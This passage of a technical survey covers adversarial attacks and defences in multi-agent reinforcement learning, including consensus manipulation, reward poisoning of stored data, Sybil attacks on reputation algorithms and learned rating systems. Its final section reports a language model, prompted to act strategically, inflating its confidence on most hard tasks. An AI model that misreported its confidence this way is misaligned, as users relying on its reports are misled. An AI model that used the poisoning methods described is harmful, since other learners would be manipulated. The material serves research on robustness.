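Figura and colleagues then let one agent, the adversary, omit the averaging step. It learns from its own rewards and sends out its parameters, but ignores the parameters it receives. The adversary may invent its rewards, but it has the same effect if it truthfully sends what it has learned about its own reward.

Suppose an honest agent's estimate starts at 0 and its only neighbour always reports 1. If the honest agent averages its estimate with the neighbour's report each round, its estimate moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After n rounds it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

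Adding honest agents only delays this, because they keep moving towards one another while the adversary stays where it is. If four honest agents start at 0 and everyone gives equal weight to all five reports, their estimate after n rounds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which passes 0.99 in round 21. With 99 honest agents, reaching that level takes 459 rounds.

In the full algorithm, honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls their estimates back. Suppose their rewards are always 0 and each first moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards 0, then averages. With N agents in total, the honest estimate settles at

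1 / (1 + (N − 1)α).

For five agents, the estimate is about 0.71 when α = 0.1 and 0.96 when α = 0.01. The team's true average would be only 0.2 even if the adversary really earned 1. For 100 agents and α = 0.01, the estimate is about 0.50, so a large team that keeps learning at a constant rate has some protection. But convergence proofs for such algorithms usually require α to shrink towards zero, and the estimate then approaches 1 whatever the size of the team.

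Figura and colleagues prove the general result in two stages. While policies are fixed, every agent's λ and v converge, with probability 1, to the values the adversary would have learned from its own rewards alone. The limit of λ solves

FᵀD(Rʲ − Fλ) = 0,

where F contains the features that describe each state and action, D contains the frequency of each state and action, and Rʲ is the adversary's average reward. No other agent's reward appears in the equation. When the policies also change, they converge to a local optimum of the adversary's objective, or as close to one as the estimates allow.

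The proof assumes exactly one adversary, bounded rewards and a network that is connected on average. All agents must use linear estimates with the same features and keep trying every action. The learning steps must shrink over time, with policies changing more slowly than estimates. The algorithm works properly under mostly the same conditions when every agent cooperates, so meeting them more carefully would not prevent the problem.

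In the simulation, five agents moved around a six-by-six grid. Each lost reward for its distance from its own target and for collisions. When all five cooperated, they learned to reach their targets within 200 training episodes. When one was an adversary, it learned a nearly optimal policy for itself and the others did much worse. In the example Figura and colleagues show, only the adversary ended at its target. One would expect this from the theorem, because the adversary's reward does not depend on whether the others reach their targets. However, the proof does not cover the neural networks the agents used, and the evidence comes from one small task.

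### Discarding extreme values

A common defence against up to H adversaries is the trimmed mean, in which each agent discards the H highest and H lowest values it receives for every parameter and averages the rest. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail. In its example, three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in one state, and each earns 4 less in another. They estimate the team's reward with two parameters, a base value and a difference between the states. An adversary constantly reports 5 and −10 for these parameters. Although the agents trim both, their estimate for the first state rises above 3, the most any honest agent earns there. This happens because the adversary can still pull each parameter towards one end of its permitted range, and the errors combine.

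Their alternative reduces each neighbour's parameters to one number before discarding anything. In a linear model, an honest learning step changes the parameters only in the direction of the current state's features φ. An agent i that receives the value parameters ṽⱼ from neighbour j can therefore calculate

φᵀ(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α|φ|²),

which estimates how far the neighbour's latest experience differed from its prediction. The estimate is exact once the agents' parameters agree. Agent i then discards up to H numbers above its own and up to H below it, averages the rest together with its own, and uses the result to adjust its parameters. It does the same for λ. An adversary may send thousands of parameters, but it can influence its neighbour only through one number for each of the two estimates.

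Suppose H is 1, an agent's own number is 0.4, its honest neighbours' numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and an adversary's is 1. The agent discards 1 and 0.3 and averages the others to get 0.5. If the adversary sends 0.55 instead, the agent keeps that value, discards 0.3 and 0.6, and gets about 0.48. The honest average is 0.45, so the adversary shifts the result in both cases. But it cannot push the result outside the range of the honest numbers, because any false value the agent keeps lies between two honest values or equals one.

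Discarding messages could also split the team into groups that ignore each other. To prevent this, the network must be (2H + 1)-robust: for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that hears from 2H + 1 or more agents outside that group. This agent can discard 2H of those messages and still hear from at least one outsider.

The condition limits how many adversaries a team can tolerate. A network in which all n agents hear one another is n/2-robust, rounded up, and no other network of that size does better. One adversary therefore requires at least five agents, two require nine and three require thirteen. In general, fewer than a quarter of the agents can be adversaries, a stricter limit than the simple majority that is enough when every honest observer sees the same true reward. (The paper's abstract counts adversaries among each agent's neighbours,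 but its proof assumes at most H in the whole network.)

Under these conditions, Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates agree in the long run and stay near the best fit to their own average reward. Their policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum, provided the adversaries' policies eventually settle. The adversaries can send any messages, including different ones to different neighbours.

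The accuracy of the estimates depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If their rewards are identical, false messages have no effect in the limit. Otherwise, honest agents with unusual rewards may lose their influence, because the method cannot distinguish their messages from false ones. Suppose four honest agents earn 0, 0, 0 and 1 at every step, and an adversary always sends a very low number. Each of the three agents that earn 0 discards the adversary's number as the lowest and the fourth honest agent's as the highest. These three therefore estimate that the team earns 0, although the honest average is 0.25.

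It also protects only the messages. An adversary can still act in the environment, for instance by blocking a corridor, and the honest agents can only learn the best response to that. They never identify the adversary. Someone also has to choose H in advance.

The simulations again used five agents on a grid, this time for 10,000 episodes, and averaged five runs. Without an adversary, discarding values with H = 1 made almost no difference to performance. Figura and colleagues then tested three adversaries separately:

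- A greedy agent sent its own estimates and never averaged.
- A faulty agent always sent the same parameters.
- A strategic agent trained its messages on the negative of the other agents' rewards.

With plain averaging, the honest agents did badly against all three, and the strategic agent led them to minimise their own rewards. With H = 1, they withstood all three. These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem directly, because the agents used neural networks and applied the single-number method only to the last layer. The earlier layers used the ordinary trimmed mean, which can mislead, as the paper's example shows.

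### Changed rewards in stored data

Discarding extreme messages does not help if someone changes the rewards before any agent learns from them. Research on this problem uses Markov games, which extend Markov decision processes to several agents. In each state, the agents choose actions simultaneously, and their joint action determines every agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A joint policy specifies what each agent does in each state.

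Each agent's best action may depend on what the others do, so learners look for an equilibrium, typically a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A dominant strategy equilibrium is stronger because each agent's policy is best whatever the others do. An attacker who can make a joint policy look like a dominant strategy equilibrium only needs to assume that the learners avoid actions that always seem worse.

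*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that can learn only from a stored set of past games. Each learner sees everyone's past actions and its own recorded rewards. An attacker alters these rewards to make the learners adopt a joint policy it has chosen, and tries to keep the total change as small as possible.

The true rewards in the following game come from an example in the paper. Suppose that each of two agents can either test its code or skip testing:

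| Choice of agent 1, agent 2 | True rewards | Rewards in the altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Test, test | 3, 3 | 1.9, 1.9 |
| Test, skip | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Skip, test | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Skip, skip | 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 |

In the true game, testing is always better than skipping. Testing earns 3 instead of 2 if the other agent tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent skips. In the altered data, skipping is better by 0.1 in both cases. Agents that learn from these data will both skip testing and earn 0 each instead of 3.

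To produce this result, the attacker has to reverse an advantage of 1 and create a margin of 0.1 in each of four comparisons, two for each agent. This requires changing the recorded rewards by a total of 4.4 for every set of four records, one per joint action, or by 440 if the data contain 100 records of each joint action. No smaller change would work, because each comparison involves different recorded rewards. If the attacker had wanted both agents to test, it would not have needed to change the data.

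More data have two opposite effects. They raise the attacker's cost, because there are more records to change. But they also make the attack possible against cautious learners, which allow for sampling error by considering every game that is consistent with the data. The attacker's chosen policy must then be dominant in all of those games. If rewards lie between −b and b and each estimated reward could be wrong by up to ρ, Wu and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the required margin is at most

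2b − (H + 1)ρ,

where H is now the number of steps in a game. In a one-step game with b = 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 20 records of each of four joint actions are enough. The theorem also needs at least one record of every joint action in every state. If any are missing, some learners will not reliably adopt the attacker's policy.

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards can grow exponentially with the number of agents, because a dominant action must look best against every combination of the others' actions. In the paper's examples that require the most change, this total is 2b × nAⁿ⁻¹ for each state, step and repetition of the data, ignoring the margin and sampling error, where n is the number of agents and A is the number of actions each one has. With b = 1 and two actions each, the total is 8 for two agents and 10,240 for ten. Other games need no change,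 so having many agents does not by itself protect a system.

### Faking a Nash equilibrium

An attacker may need fewer records if it aims only for a Nash equilibrium. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker must make its target the only equilibrium, since learners might otherwise settle on a different one. A policy without randomness is the only equilibrium exactly when each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone.

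In rock-paper-scissors, the true equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. To make both always choose rock, an attacker only has to make rock appear to beat paper. If a win is worth 1 and rock must appear to beat paper by 0.01, the attacker changes two recorded rewards by 1.01 each, for a total of 2.02. The data need to include only the five joint actions in which at least one player chooses rock, whereas the earlier attack needs all nine.

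Wu and colleagues also tested matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Rewards varied randomly around averages of 0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss. With 100 records of each outcome, the average attack cost was 99 for making both players always choose heads, compared with 198 for making heads dominant.

The difference may come only from how the two papers count changes. On the average rewards, the attacker can succeed with one change, which is to make the first player appear to win slightly more than 0.5 when it shows heads and the second shows tails. This makes heads dominant for both players. It alters each player's reward by about 1, which the 2023 paper would count as 2 and the 2024 paper counts as 1.

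An attacker generally cannot fake an equilibrium in which players randomise. Small changes in the rewards shift the probabilities in such an equilibrium, so if learners allow for any sampling error, the games they consider plausible will not all have the same equilibrium. This limits which equilibria the attacker can fake, but it does not help the learners recover the true one.

Learners that see only the altered data may be unable to detect the change, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish a corrupt reward process from its mirror image. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for multiple agents learning from stored data whose rewards had been changed. In the game about testing code, an independent copy of the true rewards would expose the change immediately.

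### When changing rewards is not enough

An attacker has less freedom if the agents learn while they act. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) model an attacker that can change each reward before an agent receives it. They call an attack successful if the number of times agents depart from the attacker's chosen policy grows more slowly than the number of steps T. It is also efficient if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T.

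An efficient attacker has to leave rewards almost unchanged when the agents follow the policy it has chosen for them, because they will follow it at nearly every step. The attacker can therefore only make the alternatives look worse. Liu and Lai prove that if altered average rewards must stay within their original range, then for some games and chosen policies, no reward attack that depends only on the current situation is both efficient and successful.

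The code-testing game is a simple example. Skipping earns 0 when the other agent also skips, and 0 is the lowest reward in the game. The attacker can lower the reward for testing to 0 as well, which creates a tie, but it cannot make testing look worse than skipping. With stored data, it would only have to raise the reward for skipping to 1.1 once, but with agents that are still acting, it would have to keep breaking the tie. Even a margin of 0.1 means adding 0.1 to both agents' rewards at every step at which they both skip, or about 2,000 over 10,000 steps, so the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to T.

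Liu and Lai also give a condition under which changing rewards is enough. At every step h of a game with H steps, each agent's true average reward under the chosen policy must be at least

η + (H − h)Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game and η is a positive margin. The second term is there because a different action now could lead to better rewards in all the remaining steps, and the attacker must outweigh that possibility with a single change.

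Suppose a game has ten steps and average rewards between 0.80 and 0.88. The condition is strictest at the first step, where it requires 0.80 to be at least η + 0.72, so the margin η can be anything up to 0.08. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the condition fails in any game with more than one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some attacks may work without it. Liu and Lai acknowledge that it may not always hold in practice.

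When the condition holds, the total change to rewards is at most m²R(T)/η for m agents, where R(T) bounds each agent's regret when nobody interferes. An attacker can therefore mislead agents that learn more efficiently with less total change, because they abandon the alternatives sooner, leaving fewer rewards to change. An attacker that can also replace the agents' actions does not need this condition, provided the chosen policy gives every agent a positive reward.

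### Paying other agents to change their behaviour

In some systems, agents may transfer part of their own reward to others. The recipient really gets the reward, so it isn't false, but being able to transfer reward can still give one agent control over another. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their attacker, which changes the records of a game, and a mechanism designer, which changes the game itself.

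Temporary payments are a fairly weak form of control. Suppose agent B earns 0.5 per round from its own work and 0.3 from helping agent A. A pays B an extra 0.4 per round for 100 rounds of help, then stops. If B chooses whichever activity has the higher average reward so far, it keeps helping for about another 100 rounds, until its average for helping falls from 0.7 to 0.5. B helps without A's payment in those later rounds, but over all 200 rounds it earns as much as it would have from its own work. If the extra 0.4 had been a false reading instead of a payment, B would have behaved the same way but earned only 0.3 per round.

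A promise can be more effective than a payment, and an agent may be able to make one without giving up any reward. Suppose agents A and B earn a reward only if they choose the same plan. Plan X gives A 3 and B 1, while plan Y gives A 1 and B 3. Agreeing on either plan is a Nash equilibrium, and the agents might take turns between the two, which would give each an average of 2.

Now suppose A can commit to paying B 3.1 whenever B chooses X and A chooses Y. If A chooses X, B earns 1 by choosing X and 0 by choosing Y. If A chooses Y, B earns 3.1 (the payment) by choosing X and 3 by choosing Y. X is now B's dominant strategy, so A's best choice is also X. A earns 3, B earns 1 and A never has to pay. An audit of completed transfers would find nothing, because the promise affects B's choice only through an outcome that does not occur.

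This advantage depends on only A being allowed to make binding promises. If B could make them too, B could promise A the same amount in the same outcome, where A chooses Y and B chooses X. The two payments would cancel out, leaving the agents with the original game.

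## Ratings that agents give one another

A learner that cannot rely on what agent B claims about itself can ask agents that have worked with B to rate it. These raters have less to gain from their claims about B than B does. But their ratings help only if their errors are largely independent and they have some reason to be accurate.

The earlier example of seven reviewers compared independent errors with identical ones, but raters often share only some of their errors. If each of n raters makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average rating has an error variance of

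σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ = 0.3, the average of a hundred ratings is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. Errors can become correlated when raters see earlier ratings first, or when they all run on the same language model.

Rating another agent accurately takes effort, and the rater often gains nothing from it. A rater may gain from a false rating if it competes for work with the agent it rates, or if the two have agreed to praise each other. Going by the majority doesn't solve this, since most raters may be wrong. Many reputation algorithms give more weight to raters that others rate well.

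### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed one such algorithm for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). It works as follows:

1. Each agent i subtracts the number of unsatisfactory results it has had from agent j from the number of satisfactory ones. It replaces any negative total with zero.
2. It divides these totals by their sum, which gives shares c_ij that add up to 1. An agent therefore cannot gain influence by giving larger ratings.
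3. The algorithm recalculates every agent's score t_j as (1 − a) Σᵢ c_ij tᵢ + a pⱼ. The starting shares p are fixed and add up to 1, and a is the weight they receive.
4. It repeats the third step until the scores settle.

An agent's score is the fraction of time a random walker spends at that agent. At each step, the walker follows a rating with probability 1 − a and otherwise restarts at an agent drawn from p. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, uses the same idea.

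Suppose A has had eight more good results than bad ones from B, and two more good than bad from M. A then gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to M. B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to M, and M divides its trust equally between A and B. With a = 0.2 and equal starting shares, every score begins at 1/3. M's score falls to 0.173 after one round, rises to 0.199 after two and settles at 0.195, while A and B each settle at 0.402.

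### Praise from duplicates

EigenTrust ignores ratings that agents give themselves, but M can register another identity and have the two praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. In the table below, M gives all its trust to its duplicates and they return all of theirs to M. A and B keep their ratings, and the quality of M's work doesn't change.

| Starting shares | M's duplicates | A | B | M | Duplicates' total |
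|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every identity | 0 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.195 | – |
| Equal for every identity | 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.373 | 0.349 |
| Equal for every identity | 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.423 | 0.492 |
| All on A | 0 | 0.492 | 0.370 | 0.138 | – |
| All on A | 1 | 0.339 | 0.217 | 0.247 | 0.198 |
| All on A | 10 | 0.339 | 0.217 | 0.247 | 0.198 |

If every agent gets an equal starting share, each new identity M creates adds another share to M's group. Kamvar and colleagues avoid this by giving starting shares only to agents trusted in advance. If only A is trusted in advance, M gains no more from ten duplicates than from one.

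But even one duplicate lifts M above B. Once the walker reaches M's group, it stays until it restarts, on average five steps later, whereas previously it left M after one step. Every identity in the group would still score zero if A and B gave M no trust.

### Which functions resist duplicates

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked which reputation functions give an agent nothing to gain from creating duplicate identities. They represented ratings as a network and let an attacker split itself into many identities. The attacker can divide the ratings it has received among these identities and invent any ratings between them, but it cannot create ratings from other agents.

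They prove that no symmetric function resists this attack unless it always ranks everyone equally. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are. EigenTrust with equal starting shares is symmetric in this sense.

In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose agent W ranks above the attacker, V. V creates a fake version of every agent, including W, and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals do. There are now two identical, unconnected networks, so a symmetric function must give the fake W the same score as the real one. V therefore controls an identity that has the same rank as W, which used to rank above V.

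Resistance thus requires some agent whose ratings count because of who it is, but that isn't sufficient, since M still gained when all the starting shares were on A. Cheng and Friedman show that certain functions based on paths from a trusted agent are resistant. For instance, a learner that trusts A could multiply the shares along each path from A to another agent and use the highest product as that agent's score. B then scores 0.8. M scores 0.2 from A's direct rating, because the path through B gives only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

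M's duplicates cannot improve on this, because every path to them must enter the group through a rating from A or B, and further steps can only lower the product. M also cannot lower the score of an agent that ranks above it, because any path through M is worth at most M's own score and so cannot be that agent's best path.

Another option, maximum flow, treats ratings as pipe capacities and measures how much trust can flow from A to each agent. With the original counts, M receives 2 directly and 2 through B, and no arrangement of duplicates can raise this total of 4. However, M can reduce what reaches others. If M has given B a rating of 5, B receives 8 from A directly and 2 through M. M can then split into two unlinked identities, one holding the ratings it received and the other its rating of B, which lowers B's total from 10 to 8. Maximum flow therefore prevents an agent from using duplicates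 to raise its own score, but the agent can sometimes still rise in rank by lowering the scores of others.

The best-path rule protects both, but it ignores all evidence outside one path, so a single mistaken rater can decide a score. A learner that trusted B instead of A might also get a different ranking. The theorem concerns only duplicates, so if A honestly overrates M, the function passes on the error.

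### Learning how to rate

These algorithms take the ratings as given. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which agents learn how to rate one another while they learn how to act.

In the main experiments, 400 agents occupy a square grid whose opposite edges join, so each has four neighbours. At each step, an agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one cooperates, it earns S and the defector earns T. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so defecting always earns more in a single round, although two agents earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

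Each agent trains two neural networks. The *dilemma policy* takes its own reputation and those of its neighbours and gives a probability of cooperating. The *evaluation policy* takes the neighbours' actions and reputations and rates each neighbour between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives:

new P = α × old P + (1 − α) × average of the neighbours' latest ratings.

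With α = 0.5, an agent's reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.775 if three of its neighbours rate it as good and one rates it as bad. If all four then rate it as bad, its reputation falls to about 0.39.

LR2 uses this reputation to alter the reward r that the agent earns in the game. The dilemma policy trains on

βr + (1 − β)Pr,

which is called reward shaping. Take β = 0.6, T = 1.3 and four cooperating neighbours. A defector earns 5.2 in the game and a cooperator earns 4. If the defector's reputation is 0 and the cooperator's is 0.75, the shaped rewards are 3.12 and 3.6, so cooperation pays more. The formula has an odd effect on losses, though. If S = −0.33, a cooperator surrounded by defectors loses 1.32. The shaped loss is the full 1.32 if its reputation is 1 but only 0.79 if its reputation is 0.

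The evaluation policy trains on a different reward. After the neighbours have updated their dilemma policies, each agent plays again and compares what it earns from each neighbour with its average across all neighbours. It learns to give ratings that lead its neighbours to act in ways that earn it more. (As printed, the formula sums these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them separately.) A penalty, weighted by μ, grows with the squared difference between an agent's rating of a neighbour and the ratings that others give the same neighbour.

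Ren and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times. They compared LR2 with agents that had no reputations and with agents that could see reputations but trained on the unshaped reward. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they tested Snowdrift, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. The table gives the fraction of actions that were cooperative after training.

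| Game (T, S) | No reputations | Reputations visible only | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift (1.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift (1.3, 0.3) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag Hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Seeing reputations was enough to produce cooperation in every game except the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation depended on the shaped reward. That reward assumes from the start that a good reputation is worth having. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) criticises LR2 for assuming what it sets out to demonstrate. It also reports that the published program by default adds four times the reputation to the reward, instead of using the formula in the LR2 paper. The published results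 probably do come from the formula, because an appendix varies β and its figures for β = 0.6 match those for LR2 elsewhere in the appendix.

Cooperation was sensitive to small changes in the game. With S = −0.33, it fell from 0.82 at T = 1.30 to 0.15 at T = 1.37. At T = 1.30, it was 0.97 when each agent had three neighbours and 0.01 when each had eight. LR2 succeeded partly because cooperators clustered together, which left them less exposed to defectors.

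The appendix also replaces the learned ratings with fixed rules. The simplest, image scoring, rates an agent good if it cooperated and bad if it defected. Simple Standing gives a bad rating only to an agent that defects against someone in good standing.

| How agents rate | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
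| Simple Standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules, but Simple Standing did better at the two highest values of T. LR2's results are also so close to those of image scoring that the agents may have learned something similar. That would fit the reputations at the end of training, which averaged below 0.1 for defectors and were still about 0.75 for cooperators at T = 1.37.

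The learned ratings therefore reflected conduct. The rater's own earnings probably helped, because a defecting neighbour reduces them directly. The penalty for disagreement does less to keep ratings accurate because, like output agreement in peer prediction, it doesn't detect a mistake that all raters share. A small penalty (μ = 0.2) produced the most cooperation, while the least cooperation at T = 1.37 occurred when agreement had the same weight as earnings.

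### Differentiating through the rating system

Lin and colleagues train their agent only on what it earns, without shaped rewards, so it has to learn the value of a good reputation on its own.

Lin and colleagues use a donation game. At each step, a donor chooses an amount x between 0 and 1 to give. The donor loses cx and the recipient gains bx, with b greater than c. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor between 0 and 1. Future donors see these ratings when they decide how much to give. The learning agent has one policy for donations and another for ratings, which the paper calls gossip.

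An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to infer from rewards alone that a donation now leads to more income later. The reciprocity gradient instead calculates this effect with the chain rule. Suppose c = 1 and b = 10, and the agent gives 0.1 more. It loses 0.1. The recipient raises its rating of the agent by 0.1, which raises the agent's average standing by, say, 0.05. If the next donor gives in proportion to standing, the agent receives 0.05 more, which is worth 0.5, for a net gain of 0.4.

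A rating can also affect its author's income, by changing how the rated agent behaves or how others treat it. These effects may pass through many agents. If sᵢ is the standing of agent i, its total effect on the standing of agent j is

dsⱼ/dsᵢ = ∂sⱼ/∂sᵢ + Σₖ (∂sⱼ/∂sₖ)(dsₖ/dsᵢ).

The first term is the direct effect, and the sum adds every route whose last step runs through another agent k. Automatic differentiation software can evaluate all the routes in one backward pass over a recorded episode.

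This requires knowing how the other agents rate and donate. The learner estimates it in three stages:

1. It plays the game and records the other agents' public actions and ratings.
2. It trains neural networks to predict them.
3. It replays the episode with these networks in place of the other agents, and adjusts its own policies in the direction that increases its simulated income.

The learner thus learns to influence others through gossip. In one experiment, it played with an agent that always defected and another that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. To earn a lot, the learner had to build its own reputation and praise the second agent so that it would keep giving. It learned to rate large donations highly and small ones poorly. It earned 2.225 per interaction, 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation, and its policies were similar in all 20 runs. Three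 standard reinforcement learning methods earned between 69% and 80% of the benchmark, and their donations and ratings hardly varied with circumstances.

Lin and colleagues had less success when they trained only the donation policy against two agents that used Stern Judging, a stricter norm that also gives a bad rating for helping an agent in bad standing. The learner found a policy that depended on its partner's reputation in seven of ten runs. It needed 100 episodes of random play to model the norm, and its simulated income still exceeded its real income by about 1.0 per interaction.

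### When accurate ratings pay

The reciprocity gradient does not favour accurate ratings for their own sake. In another experiment, all agents, including the learner, donated according to the recipient's reputation. The other agents always gave a rating equal to the donation they had received, while the learner trained only its ratings. It learned to give everyone a rating close to 1, whatever they had donated. These dishonest ratings raised the other agents' reputations, which increased donations throughout the group, including those to the learner.

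Lin and colleagues say that when the learner played against agents that used Simple Standing or Stern Judging, its ratings came to match the norm and were close to the donations. But they describe the ratings as constant in their summary of the same experiments, so it is unclear how much the learner distinguished between good and bad conduct.

Even the successful ratings of the cooperator and defector depended on repeated meetings. When each donor met each recipient only once per episode, the learner's income fell to 80% of the benchmark and its ratings became constant in all seven runs. The gradient that trained the rating policy shrank to about a fifth of its previous size. A rater that will not meet the same agent again has little to gain from describing it accurately. This is a problem for any platform that matches strangers.

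Larger groups also weaken a rater's influence. In a group of N agents that all rate one another, each agent supplies only one of the N − 1 ratings that determine another agent's reputation. When about half of the other agents gave more if praised and the rest always defected, the learner earned 1.20 per interaction in a group of three and between 0.58 and 0.96 in groups of 5 to 30.

A good reputation did not guarantee good conduct either. Lin and colleagues also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5. Against two agents that used Stern Judging, the learner averaged 3.62 per round by periodically defecting against partners in good standing before its own rating fell. Accurate ratings did not prevent these defections because each rating came only after the defection.

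### Dishonest raters

Neither study added raters designed to lie, and neither let an agent register twice. Ren and colleagues tested adversarial agents, but these ignored the reputation reward and aren't described as giving false ratings. At T = 1.30 and S = −0.33, replacing 10% of the population with them cut cooperation from 0.82 to 0.35, and replacing 30% eliminated it. In Lin and colleagues' study, every agent except the learner followed fixed rules, so only the learner could discover that false ratings benefited it. They didn't test populations in which every agent learns, which they leave to future work.

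High cooperation is also weak evidence that ratings are accurate. If every agent cooperates, a rater that always answers "good" is right every time, but it would also call a defector "good" if one joined later. The average reputations of cooperators and defectors in LR2 are better evidence, because they show whether cooperators are rated higher than defectors.

Both studies also made conduct easy to judge, because raters saw exactly what their partners had done. Defectors chose not to help, and no agent tried to help and failed. By contrast, an agent that receives a software patch may not know whether the patch works, so its honest rating could be wrong.

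## Experiments with language models that gain by sounding reliable

Several experiments put language models in markets where sellers can gain by sounding reliable. The models either sell their work or choose among sellers as buyers. Most of these experiments describe the payoffs in a prompt. In these, the model receives no money, and its weights stay the same whatever its payoff.

Such experiments can show that a model recognises an incentive and acts on it, as the models did when Zhou and colleagues made selection depend on reported confidence. If two prompts differ only in their payoffs, the payoffs must explain any systematic difference in the reports. But the results don't show how often a deployed agent would misreport, because a prompt that tells a model to act strategically already encourages misreporting. Training could also produce different behaviour from prompting, since a model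 repeatedly rewarded for confident answers might learn to inflate its confidence even when no prompt mentions a payoff.

### A fee for being trusted

In *The Confidence Game*, a user has one task in each of two rounds. A completed task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay an agent 0.1 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails.

The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Delegating is therefore worth 0.75 to the user on average if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, compared with 0.5 for doing the task herself. She should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is at least 60%.

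Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides. How she should interpret the report depends on two hidden traits:

- **Honesty.** An honest agent always reports truthfully. A strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.
- **Ability.** An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds only 20% easy.

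The user starts with a probability for each trait and updates both as she learns more. She has to delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds at it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep her from seeing it fail by reporting low confidence, but it then gives up the fee.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. If she expects every agent to report truthfully, she takes a high report as proof that the task is easy. Honest and strategic agents fail on easy tasks equally often, so after a failure she still thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest. A strategic agent with a hard task can then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails. A low report would harm it, because the user would lower her estimate of the probability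 that it is able from 50% to 20%.

Now suppose she expects strategic agents to report high confidence every time. A high report then implies a 62% chance of success, so she still delegates. But if the agent fails, she puts the chance that it is honest at only 13% and won't delegate to it again.

In that case, bluffing on a hard task gains the agent a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing it the next one. If the first round has weight δ in the agent's payoff and the second has weight 1 − δ, bluffing every time pays only when

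δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. Below that, the agent cannot always bluff in equilibrium, because failures would cost it too much, and it cannot always be honest, because failures would then cost it nothing. With these starting beliefs, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. If the user trusts the agent enough to overlook one failure, it bluffs on all of them.

The understatement described in the first section can occur in equilibrium only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, the honest agents' reports are enough to make high confidence a better sign of an easy task than low confidence.

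### A model that knew its chances

In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played the agent. The prompt gave the model its exact chance of success, which rules out miscalibration as a cause of false reports. It also told the model that it was able and strategic, that it should maximise its payoff, and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment simulated the user with a calculation rather than another model, and collected only the first round's report. For each kind of task, it took 20 samples at each of four values of δ for each of 25 combinations of the user's beliefs, or 4,000 samples in all.

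The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where it knew it had only a 15% chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, so it rarely understated its chances.

At the highest δ, the equilibrium agent always bluffs if the user's beliefs allow her to trust it, but the model bluffed on only 72% of hard tasks. One reason is that it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to accept a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. When its payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

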